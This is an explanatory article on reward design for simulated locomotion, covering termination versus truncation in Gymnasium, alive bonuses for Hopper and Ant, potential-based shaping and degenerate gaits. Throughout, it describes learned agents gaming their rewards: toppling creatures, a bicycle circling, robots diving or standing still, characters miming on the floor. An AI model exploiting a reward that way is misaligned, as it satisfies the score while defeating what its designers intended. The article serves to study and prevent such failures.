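# Reward Design for Simulated Locomotion: Termination Signals, Degenerate Gaits and the Specification of Interpretable Behaviour

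## Rewards, episode endings and the Hopper and Ant robots

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Much of the basic work on robots happens in simulation, where falls cause no damage. Two simulated robots, Hopper and Ant, appear throughout this literature. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, and Ant has four legs. The task for both is to move forward. Both belong to Gymnasium, a free software library that the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains.

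### Reward, return and value

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves from one state to another and returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

CartPole, the beginner's exercise in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, is a simple example with all of these parts. A cart on a track carries a pole on a hinge. The state consists of the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The action is a push to the left or right, and each step gives a reward of 1 until the pole tips over. One reasonable policy is to push the cart towards the side to which the pole leans.

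Training does not aim at the largest reward on the next step. It aims at the largest return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, a number slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the return is about 9.6 if the pole falls after ten steps and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if it never falls. The value of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows its policy. An upright, steady pole therefore has a value near 100 under a good policy, while a pole leaning too far to recover has a value of a few points under any policy.

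Researchers have long asked whether one number per step is enough to express a goal. In the slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". They advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. The rewards for Hopper and Ant follow this advice closely, which leads to difficulties.

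### How an episode ends

Training proceeds in episodes. A reset puts the robot in its starting position, with a little random noise added, and the agent then acts step by step until the episode ends. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), the paper that describes the library, distinguishes two ways an episode can end.

An episode terminates when it reaches a state that ends the task, such as the pole tipping over, the robot falling or the agent reaching the goal, and no reward after that counts. An episode is truncated when time runs out, even though the task could have continued. The usual mathematical description of a task contains states, actions, transitions and rewards, with no separate element for termination. Towers and colleagues explain that theorists instead represent termination as a move into an absorbing state, an imagined state that leads only to itself and gives zero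 reward.

The distinction matters because of the way most algorithms learn. They do not wait for the end of an episode to see what the return was. They bootstrap, which means that they use the estimated value of the next state in place of the rewards that would follow it. The learning target for a step is then:

- r + γ × (estimated value of the next state), if the episode continues or a time limit has cut it off
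- r alone, if the episode has terminated

In the CartPole example with a good policy, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if time runs out while the pole is upright, and 1 if the pole tips over. An algorithm that treats the two endings alike will sometimes give the same upright state a target of 100 and sometimes 1, depending on a time limit that the agent does not observe.

Many programmers made this mistake. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used to report both kinds of ending through a single flag, "done". The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a check of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022 (DQN is a widely taught learning algorithm). Only one of the four handled the difference correctly. Since version 0.26, Gym's step function has returned two flags, "terminated" and "truncated".

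The choice between termination and truncation can also change what the agent should do. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, a car may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, so it finishes more slowly but stays on the road. Gymnasium's car-racing task switched from truncation to termination on completion of the track in version 1.0.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

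Classifying an ending as termination or truncation therefore partly means deciding what the task is. In its post on the two flags, the Farama Foundation classifies a robot walking out of bounds as truncation because it considers the boundary a restriction of the set-up rather than part of the task. If a time limit is part of the task, reaching it counts as termination, and the agent needs to know how much time remains.

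Ending an episode when the robot falls, known as early termination, is also a design choice. The simulator could continue after the fall, and a robot on its side can still push against the floor. At the other extreme is a continuing task, which has no separate episodes and still counts rewards after a fall or a reset. Early termination is common well beyond Gymnasium. For instance, mujocolab's robot-learning framework supplies ready-made rules for ending an episode when the body sinks below a minimum height or tilts past a maximum angle, and it registers time-outs separately as truncation.

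### Two bodies in a simulator

The physics comes from MuJoCo, a simulator for jointed bodies in contact with their surroundings. It computes the forces at the joints and the floor from the positions and velocities of the body parts and the torques of the motors, then advances the simulation by a few thousandths of a second. Gymnasium repeats this step several times per action and turns the simulation into a learning problem by adding observations, a reward and a rule for ending the episode.

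The Hopper and Ant models date from around 2012 and are "not realistic relative to actual robot systems", according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. They still became standard and have appeared in "hundreds if not thousands" of papers. According to the same post, current algorithms can solve even the hardest of the MuJoCo environments.

Hopper moves in a vertical plane, so it can move forward and back, move up and down, and tip over, but it cannot fall sideways. It has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, with a motor at each of the three hinge joints between them. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1, one per motor. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page for the environment, lists eleven observations, namely the height and angle of the torso, the three joint angles, and six velocities. The observations omit the horizontal position so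 that the policy cannot depend on how far the robot has come.

Ant moves in three dimensions. Each of its four legs has two parts and two motors, for eight motors in all. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* gives the robot's height as 75 centimetres and its weight as 911 grams. The robot's 105 observations are 27 positions and velocities and 78 numbers for the external forces on the body parts.

### The reward and the health check

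The reward of Hopper at each step is the alive bonus plus the forward reward minus the control cost. Ant has the same three terms and one more deduction, for contact forces. The defaults in version 5, the current one, are these:

| | Hopper-v5 | Ant-v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alive bonus (healthy_reward) | 1 per healthy step | 1 per healthy step |
| Forward reward | 1 × forward speed of the torso, in m/s | 1 × forward speed of the torso, in m/s |
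| Control cost | 0.001 × sum of squared actions | 0.5 × sum of squared actions |
| Contact cost | none | 0.0005 × sum of squared contact forces, each clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| Healthy height of the torso | above 0.7 m | 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| Healthy angle of the torso | −0.2 to 0.2 radians | no condition |
| Other health conditions | all other observed values, before clipping, between −100 and 100 | all state values finite |
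| Duration of one step | 0.008 s | 0.05 s |
| Time limit | 1000 steps (8 s) | 1000 steps (50 s) |

The blog post *Mujoco* (2020) prints a logged step from version 3 of Hopper, taken right after a reset, with the foot motor at full power in one direction and the other two motors off. The torso drifted backwards at 0.0099 metres per second. The reward was 0.9891, made up of an alive bonus of 1 for being upright, minus 0.0099 for the drift and 0.001 for using the motor. At the start of training, nearly all of Hopper's reward comes from the alive bonus.

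Later the forward term matters most. A Hopper that only stands for the full 1000 steps collects about 1000 points before discounting. The reference page lists a reward threshold of 3800, the score at which the task counts as solved. A Hopper that stays healthy to the end needs an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second to reach it. The threshold for Ant is 6000.

The control cost matters far more in Ant than in Hopper, although the term looks the same in both. With all three motors at full power, Hopper loses only 0.003 points per step. With all eight motors at full power, Ant loses 4, as much as it would gain by running at four metres per second. Ant's contact cost is much smaller. It is calculated from 78 clipped force values and can never exceed 0.039 per step.

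Hopper's health check is strict about posture. The robot starts with its torso at a height of 1.25 metres, and a lean of just over 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) forward or back makes it unhealthy. Ant's check is much looser. It has no condition on orientation, so an Ant on its back remains healthy as long as the centre of its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner from the same collection, has no alive bonus or health check in the code that *Mujoco* reproduces, so its episodes end only at the time limit.

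Designers choose these ranges for a particular body. When the Farama Foundation shows how to load models of real four-legged robots into the Ant environment, one of the first things it changes is the healthy height range, which it sets to 0.48 to 0.68 metres for the ANYmal B and 0.195 to 0.75 metres for the smaller Unitree Go1. It recommends starting the control cost weight at zero and raising it as needed.

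By default, the episode ends when the robot becomes unhealthy. If terminate_when_unhealthy is set to False, the episode runs to the 1000-step limit whatever happens to the robot. In version 5, a fallen Hopper then gets no alive bonus while it is down. It still receives the forward reward, so a torso that slides along the floor at two metres per second earns nearly two points a step.

### Changes to the alive bonus

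Papers on these robots span ten years and several versions of the code, which differ in ways that affect how falls are handled. The first version appeared in Gym in 2016. Version 1 raised the time limit to 1000 steps. Versions up to 2 accepted no extra arguments, according to older Farama Foundation documentation, so a researcher who wanted episodes to continue after a fall had to change the code or write a wrapper. Version 3 made the health ranges and the termination rule adjustable. Version 5 arrived with Gymnasium 1.0.0 on 8 October 2024, and the release notes up to April 2026 list no newer version of Hopper or Ant.

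Version 5 also changed when the alive bonus applies. According to the reference page for Hopper, the robot now receives the bonus only on healthy steps, whereas a bug in earlier code gave it on every step. The older code suggests that the bug affected only the step on which the robot falls, and only with termination switched on. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, a version of the robot in another library with the same default weights, gives the bonus if the robot is healthy or if termination is on. The copy of version 3 in *Mujoco*, though damaged, fits the same formula. With termination on, that condition always holds, but the episode ends at the first unhealthy step. With termination off, the bonus depends on health alone, as it does today, so a fallen Hopper would not keep collecting a point per step, although the reference page's wording implies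 that it did.

If version 4 kept this formula, the bug added one undeserved point per fall. The Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the fix. A likely reason is that untrained robots fall early, and one point is a sizeable part of the return from a very short episode.

Code in the older style works differently. *Mujoco* prints the program for Walker2d, a two-legged relative of Hopper, which adds an alive bonus of 1 on every step unconditionally and checks separately whether the episode has ended. If the ending rule is removed from such a program, a robot lying flat on the ground still receives the bonus. An experiment "without termination" can therefore give either of two quite different rewards for lying down, and readers can tell which only from the experiment's code.

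### Gaits, wanted and unwanted

A gait is a repeating pattern of limb movements that carries a body along, such as a walk, trot or gallop, or Hopper's series of hops. A degenerate gait is a way of moving that earns high reward but is not what the designer wanted. Typical examples are the rolling Hopper and the wiggling Ant that researchers observed after removing the termination rule.

Neither reward contains a term for legs, feet or hops. The forward reward depends only on the torso's displacement, so any motion that carries the torso at a given speed earns the same forward reward. A Hopper with the standard set-up still learns to hop, partly because of the rule for ending episodes.

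## Reward shaping and its early failures in learned movement

Degenerate gaits appeared before Hopper and Ant. In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims published simulated creatures that could walk, swim and jump, but the first ones bred to move over land fell over. Four years later, two researchers in Copenhagen tried to train a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, and it rode in circles. A theorem from 1999 shows how to reward progress without making circling worthwhile. It does not fix the problem with Sims's falling creatures, because their score measured the wrong thing from the start.

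### Creatures that fell over

Sims's creatures were made of connected blocks, with a small neural network that controlled the torques at the joints. Sims used an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. The program tested a population of creatures, kept the highest scorers and replaced the rest with altered copies and combinations of the survivors. The score, called fitness, has the same role as the return in reinforcement learning. Unlike Hopper's fixed body, the creatures' bodies evolved along with their controllers.

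Sims defined a land creature's fitness as its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that he had hoped for limbs or snake-like motions. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and toppled over, and some added a somersault to keep moving.

Geometry explains the high scores. A rigid pole that topples about its foot moves its centre sideways by half its height. The centre of a ten-metre pole therefore moves five metres, an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds, without the pole using its joints. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. The fitness measure did not distinguish this movement from walking, and the starting position supplied the energy for it.

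Sims kept speed as the objective but let each creature settle before measurement began. The simulation first ran without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tall body could no longer raise its score by falling over.

A change to the score can also create a new loophole. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that did not move. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose almost tenfold, but the creatures that earned them were long poles with a heavy "head" on top, which kicked off the ground, fell head first and swung their foot into the air. Their scores were consistent with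 excellent jumping, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching them move.

Lehman and colleagues distinguish such cases from those caused by flaws in the simulator. In one experiment with soft-bodied robots, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Tiny creatures evolved, and their lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The simulator's correction pushed those cells back up, which made the creatures vibrate across the ground. Better physics solved that problem but would not have helped Sims, whose creatures fell as real towers would.

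The collection contains 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions that researchers sent in after a call. It therefore can't show how often such things happen, but its authors believe that the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a gap between the selection criterion researchers intend and the one they actually apply.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in two stages. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the first stage, in which the agent learned to balance. The agent observed the bicycle's lean, the first and second derivatives of that lean, and the angle and angular speed of the handlebars. It could turn the handlebars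 or shift its weight. The only signal was a punishment when the bicycle fell, after which it started again from the same place. On average the agent needed about 500 falls before it could stay up for 1000 seconds.

Riding to a goal is harder to learn from such a sparse signal, because an agent that wanders at random seldom reaches a distant goal and receives the reward. The usual solution is reward shaping, which adds reward terms that guide learning towards the wanted behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen quotes their explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016): "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

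Suppose the reward is one point per metre of progress towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres gets 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres further away on each lap, so it earns 40 points per lap. If the goal is 400 metres away, a direct ride earns 400 points for progress and ends the episode. Ten laps earn as much, and the bicycle can keep earning points for as long as it stays upright.

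Reaching the goal was a perfectly good objective here. The added hint replaced it with a different one.

### A shaping reward that cancels out

The repair is to charge for retreat as much as the agent earns for approach, with a correction for discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, gave this idea a general form. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. It could be the distance covered so far or a guess at how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward:

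F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. The proof takes only a few lines. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum is:

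γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Klassen shows the effect on a small example without discounting. A bicycle can move forward or back along a line of four positions, and from the fourth it can move onto the goal. The move onto the goal has a reward of 100, and every other move has a reward of −1. The one-sided bonus adds 3 points for each forward move along the line. The potential-based version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. The table shows the total rewards for a bicycle that starts at the second position.

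| | Original reward | One-sided bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One move forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Direct ride to the goal | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| Ten moves forward and back, then a direct ride | 78 | 114 | 84 |

With the one-sided bonus, each detour adds a point, so the best strategy is never to finish. With the potential, a detour loses 2 points, as it did under the original reward. Both complete rides score 6 points more than they did under the original reward, and this difference equals the potential of the goal minus that of the starting position.

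Some moves in a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, and with discounting the loop as a whole can have a small non-zero sum. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this correction to the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward. Looping still cannot raise a policy's total, because the shaping rewards over the whole future add up to −Φ(s₀).

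Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added transition reward without this form changes the best policy in some tasks. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) accordingly does not claim that the rewards a language model writes in its experiments leave the best policy unchanged. It warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes, whereas a one-time bonus for a milestone at least cannot accumulate.

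The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential of a state is its value under the best policy. The best action then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can help. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid and lost a point with each move. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which approximates the total reward still to come. Potentials of this kind cut learning time substantially.

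The gain is smaller for a complicated body. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of simulated humanoid walking, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but that its terms were less sensitive to their weights. This is useful for legged robots, whose rewards often combine many terms with hand-tuned weights.

### What remains when an episode ends

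The proof relied on the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrinking to zero, which does not happen in an episode that ends after a few dozen steps. The state in which the episode ends also depends on the agent's actions, so the term can favour one policy over another.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. From a neighbouring state with potential zero, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1000γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the second state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is zero. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 109.9 and 990.

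For a walking robot, the worthless ending could be a fall. Suppose the robot is rewarded like the pole in CartPole, with 1 point per step until it falls and γ = 0.99. Walking indefinitely then returns 100, and a dive that ends in a fall after ten steps returns 9.6. To get the robot moving, the designer adds a potential of 40 times its forward speed in metres per second. The robot starts at rest, so Φ(s₀) is zero. A robot that keeps walking still has a return of 100, because its leftover term vanishes. A robot that dives and hits the ground at 3 metres per second ends in a state with a potential of 120. Its return becomes:

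9.6 + 0.99¹⁰ × 120 = 118.1

Diving is now better than walking. In this example, falling gives a higher return whenever the potential of the fallen state exceeds 100, the value of continuing to walk.

The solution is to keep the shaping reward on the final step and set the potential of the terminal state to zero. If the robot is moving at 2.9 metres per second just before it lands, the final step then subtracts 116 points, the full potential it had built up, and the dive returns 9.6 again. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the final shaping reward, but now shows that this fails because the leftover term moves back by one step. In the same example, the dive would still return 115.5.

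The goal in Klassen's line of positions has a potential of 9, which seems to break this rule but does no harm, because every complete ride ends at that goal and receives the same 9 points. Grześ shows that without discounting, any potential is safe if all terminal states share it. With discounting, even a shared positive potential is worth more the sooner the episode ends.

Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of agents that cross a grid with patches of lava, sets it to zero only at the goal and in the lava, and leaves it unchanged at the limit of 324 steps. Leaving it unchanged can alter the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or about 8 per cent of that potential if γ is 0.99. With the same γ and Hopper's limit of 1000 steps,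 the bound would be below 0.01 per cent.

The right treatment depends on what the algorithm does at the time limit. If it bootstraps, the estimated value of the last state already includes future shaping rewards, which cancel the leftover term, so setting the potential to zero would introduce an error. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a true ending, nothing cancels the term and Grześ's rule applies.

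Even a correct potential can make falling look attractive at first. For a robot with a destination, a natural potential is minus the distance to it. If the robot falls 50 metres short and the potential jumps from −50 to zero, the shaping reward for that step is +50. This does not change the optimal policy, because a robot that stays upright collects the same discounted total over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still 50 metres from the goal earns half a point per step, which adds up to 50 after discounting if the robot stands there forever. But an untrained agent receives all 50 points at once when it falls and has little experience of the alternative. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* predicts more deaths early in training for this reason.

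Raising the potential of every non-terminal state by 100 makes the agent lose 50 points for falling instead of gaining 50, and reduces its reward on all other steps by 1 point. The best policy is the same in both versions, but an agent may learn it at quite different speeds.

### A wrong objective stays wrong

The theorem guarantees that the shaped reward has the same best policy as the original, but not that this policy is what the designer wanted. Potential-based shaping would have stopped the bicycle from gaining reward by riding in circles, since reaching the goal was the right objective. It would not have taught one of Sims's tall creatures to walk, because if a body covers more ground by falling than by any other movement, falling remains the best policy under every potential.

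The same holds for a Hopper whose episodes continue after a fall. Suppose rolling along the floor earns more reward than hopping, and the designer tries to discourage it by adding a potential equal to 10 times the torso's height in metres. The torso starts at 1.25 metres, so the initial potential is 12.5. If the robot drops to 0.25 metres and keeps rolling, it loses about 10 points in the first step and 0.025 points in each later step. If it stays at its starting height, it loses 0.125 points in every step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the discounted losses total 12.5 points in both cases, so rolling keeps its full advantage over hopping.

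A penalty for every time step that the torso spends near the floor subtracts far more reward from a rolling robot than from a hopping one. It can therefore make hopping the better policy, and researchers later used a height penalty to discourage rolling. The theorem does not cover such a penalty, because it can change which gait is best. The designer has to decide how low is too low and how much reward to subtract at each time step below that height. If those numbers are wrong, the robot may learn another unwanted gait.

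## How ending an episode at a fall acts as part of the reward

Early termination penalises falling without adding a term to the reward. When the episode ends, the robot loses all the reward it could still have collected. That loss depends on the rest of the reward, so the same termination rule can favour a robot that runs, one that stands still or one that throws itself to the floor.

### The benchmark tasks of 2016

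*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared eight learning algorithms on 31 simulated tasks. The robots include Hopper, Ant and several similar robots, and the goal for all of them is to move forward as quickly as possible. In the table, v is forward speed and ‖a‖² is the sum of squared actions.

| Robot | Constant per step | Other reward terms | The episode ends when |
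|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | v − 0.005‖a‖² | height is below 0.7 m, or lean exceeds 0.2 radians |
| Walker | none | v − 0.005‖a‖² | height is below 0.8 m or above 2.0 m, or lean exceeds 1.0 radian |
| Ant | 0.05 | v − 0.005‖a‖² − contact cost | height is below 0.2 m or above 1.0 m |
| Humanoid | 0.2 | v − 0.0005‖a‖² − costs for contact and for sideways or vertical speed | height is below 0.8 m or above 2.0 m |
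| Half-Cheetah | none | v − 0.05‖a‖² | time runs out |

The discount factor is 0.99 and the time limit is 500 steps. The paper gives Hopper's angle condition as |θ| < 0.2, which would end the episode whenever the robot stood upright. This is almost certainly a misprint for |θ| > 0.2, since the copy of Gym's code in *Mujoco* treats angles between −0.2 and 0.2 as healthy. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Kota, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) contains the same misprint.

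The constants and the rules for ending an episode together determine how much reward an agent loses by falling. Duan and colleagues do not explain why Hopper's constant is twenty times Ant's, or why Walker has none.

### What a fall costs

The absorbing state has a value of zero, so a robot that falls loses the total reward it would have received by staying up. If that total would have been negative, falling increases the robot's return.

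Suppose a Hopper can stand still, hop at 3 metres per second for ever, or dive forward at 4 metres per second and fall after ten steps. Its reward per step is its speed plus a constant, ignoring the small control cost. With a constant of 1 and γ = 0.99, the three returns are:

- standing: 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100
- hopping: (3 + 1)/(1 − 0.99) = 400
- diving: (4 + 1) × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 47.8

Other constants give other rankings. The last column adds a robot that falls on the spot in its first step.

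| Constant per step | Stand still | Hop | Dive | Fall at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 47.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 38.2 | 0 |
| −1 | −100 | 200 | 28.7 | −1 |
| −3 | −300 | 0 | 9.6 | −3 |

With the alive bonus, standing still scores higher than diving. Without it, diving scores higher, because a robot that stands still earns nothing and so loses nothing by falling. If the robot loses a point for every step it stands, standing for ever loses 100 points and falling at once loses only 1. When the constant reward added at each step is below about −2.9, diving scores higher than even hopping, although the robot, the physics and the ending rule are unchanged.

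In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the episode ends after T steps, the increase is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. This bias also affects rewards learned from human demonstrations.

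The theorem on potential-based shaping gives another way to understand the alive bonus. Suppose every state from which the episode continues has a potential of 100, and the absorbing state has a potential of zero. The shaping reward is then 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 on an ordinary step, which cancels the alive bonus, and −100 on the step of the fall. Shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. A Hopper with an alive bonus of 1 therefore has the same best policy as a Hopper with no bonus and a fine of about 100 points for falling. (The fine is 99 if the robot still gets the bonus on the step in which it falls.)

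A penalty of 99 on the tenth step comes to 90.4 after discounting, and would lower the total for the dive in the table's second row from 38.2 to −52.2. This is 52.2 points below standing still, the same gap as in the first row. By the same calculation, the constant of 0.05 for Ant is equivalent to a penalty of about 5 points, and the constant of 0.2 for Humanoid to about 20. Some later experiments apply such a penalty explicitly, as a reset cost.

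Negative rewards are useful when reaching the goal ends the episode. In Mountain Car, another task in the 2016 benchmark, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The reward is −1 plus the car's height, and the episode ends at a height of 0.6, so the best policy is to get out as soon as possible.

The benchmark's cart-pole swing-up task instead ends the episode on a failure, when the cart goes too far to either side. The agent has to swing a hanging pole upright by moving the cart. The reward at each step is the cosine of the pole's angle, which is −1 when the pole hangs straight down. The agent could escape the negative rewards by driving out of bounds, but the task subtracts 100 points for doing so. With γ = 0.99, leaving the pole hanging forever also gives a return of −100, so driving out of bounds brings no advantage. Duan and colleagues do not say whether they chose the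 penalty for this reason.

Designers of legged robots still use the positive constant. *HuMBLE* (2026), which uses recordings of human motion to train robots to move, includes a constant survival reward. Its stated purposes are to discourage premature termination and to keep the total reward positive. Without the constant, a reward with many penalties can drop below zero, and the robot can then avoid further penalties by falling, which ends the episode.

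### Standing still and diving forward

Hopping has the highest return in the first three rows of the table, yet a robot trained on those rewards may never learn to hop. An untrained robot has never hopped, so training can only compare the clumsy movements it can already make. Duan and colleagues warn of apparent local optima early in training, meaning policies that small changes make worse, and they name two: "staying at the origin or diving forward slowly".

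Duan and colleagues observed a fast version of the dive in Walker, which has no alive bonus. The REINFORCE algorithm tended to produce policies that jumped forward and fell over. Its average score over training was 507, against 1383 for TNPG, which limits how much each update changes the policy. Both algorithms trained on the same reward, so the reward allowed a better gait. Duan and colleagues attribute the behaviour to premature convergence, but they did not test whether an alive bonus would have helped.

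Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested how the size of the alive bonus affects learning. They trained Walker2D in the Bullet simulator with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, ten times each, using TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience by bootstrapping. They scored all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the robot had too much difficulty discovering a basic walk and ended up falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step.

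A bonus of 5 does not make standing the best policy, since a robot that walks without falling earns the bonus as well as the reward for its speed. But beginners fall. Suppose a beginner walks at 2 metres per second and has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step. With a bonus b, its expected return is:

(2 + b)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99)

With a bonus of b = 1, the beginner's return from walking is 151, against 100 for standing still, so even clumsy walking is worthwhile. With b = 5, the return is 352 for walking and 500 for standing still, so the beginner would have to walk at almost 5 metres per second, or fall much less often, for walking to give the higher return.

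If an action specifies target angles for the joints instead of torques, a single constant action can hold a robot upright. Reda and colleagues found that robots controlled this way get stuck standing more easily, especially Walker2D.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports the same problem with a much simpler method, which tries random changes to a policy and moves towards those that score better. On Gym's robots with alive bonuses, this method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Gym's Humanoid has a bonus of 5 per step, so standing through a full episode scores 5000 minus a small penalty for effort. The remedy was to subtract the bonus during training. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) adopted the same remedy for Humanoid, where policies had also settled into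 standing still.

Removing the alive bonus helped random search but hurt TD3. The robots and simulators also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that no single bonus value suits every algorithm. The bonus is partly a training aid, although it appears in the reward as if it described the task.

### Keeping useless experience out of training

Early termination also changes the data from which the robot learns. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to imitate short recordings of human movement, such as walks and backflips. An episode ended when the torso, the head or certain other parts touched the ground, and the character earned nothing for the remaining time. Fallen characters have difficulty returning to the movement they should imitate, so without early termination, most of the data from early training would show them struggling on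 the floor, and the neural network would devote much of its capacity to those states. The paper therefore describes early termination as a "curating mechanism" for the data.

They trained characters with and without the rule and then tested all of them with the rule switched off. Each training episode started at a random point in the recording. A score of 1 is the highest possible return.

| Skill | With early termination | Without early termination |
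|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several runs. Ending the episode at a fall made a large difference for the acrobatic skills and hardly any for walking.

Without early termination, some characters fell and mimed the movement while lying on the ground. They could earn reward this way because the orientations and speeds of the joints make up three quarters of the imitation reward, and a character can match many of them on its back. Early termination removes both this source of reward and the useless data, so the experiment cannot show which effect matters more. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) explains that the Hopper in the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of tasks,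 gets zero reward when it topples, but its episode continues. The Hopper therefore loses the reward but still produces the useless data.

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of early termination. They begin with a constrained task, in which the agent has to maximise its reward while keeping its total cost, which is counted separately, within a budget. For example, a robot that must never fall could have a cost of 1 per fall and a budget of zero. They convert the constrained task into an ordinary one by ending the episode as soon as the agent exceeds the budget and giving it a final reward rₑ. If rₑ is low enough, the two tasks have the same best policy, because no gain from exceeding the budget can make up for the final reward. In the last row of the earlier table, where diving is worth 9.6 and hopping 0, an extra −11 on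 the step of the fall would be enough to make hopping the better choice.

They also calculate how much learning the conversion can save. Their result covers deterministic tasks with a finite number of states in which the agent can never leave the forbidden states. It concerns the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, compared with the best policy. In the worst case, early termination reduces this loss by a factor of at least:

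(number of states)/(number of states − number of forbidden states + 1)

If 900 of 1000 states are forbidden, the factor is about 10. Hopper has infinitely many states, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the experiments also favour early termination. TD3 learned to move Hopper, Walker and Humanoid with early termination and failed on all three without it. Sun and colleagues removed the alive bonus during training to make the two conditions comparable.

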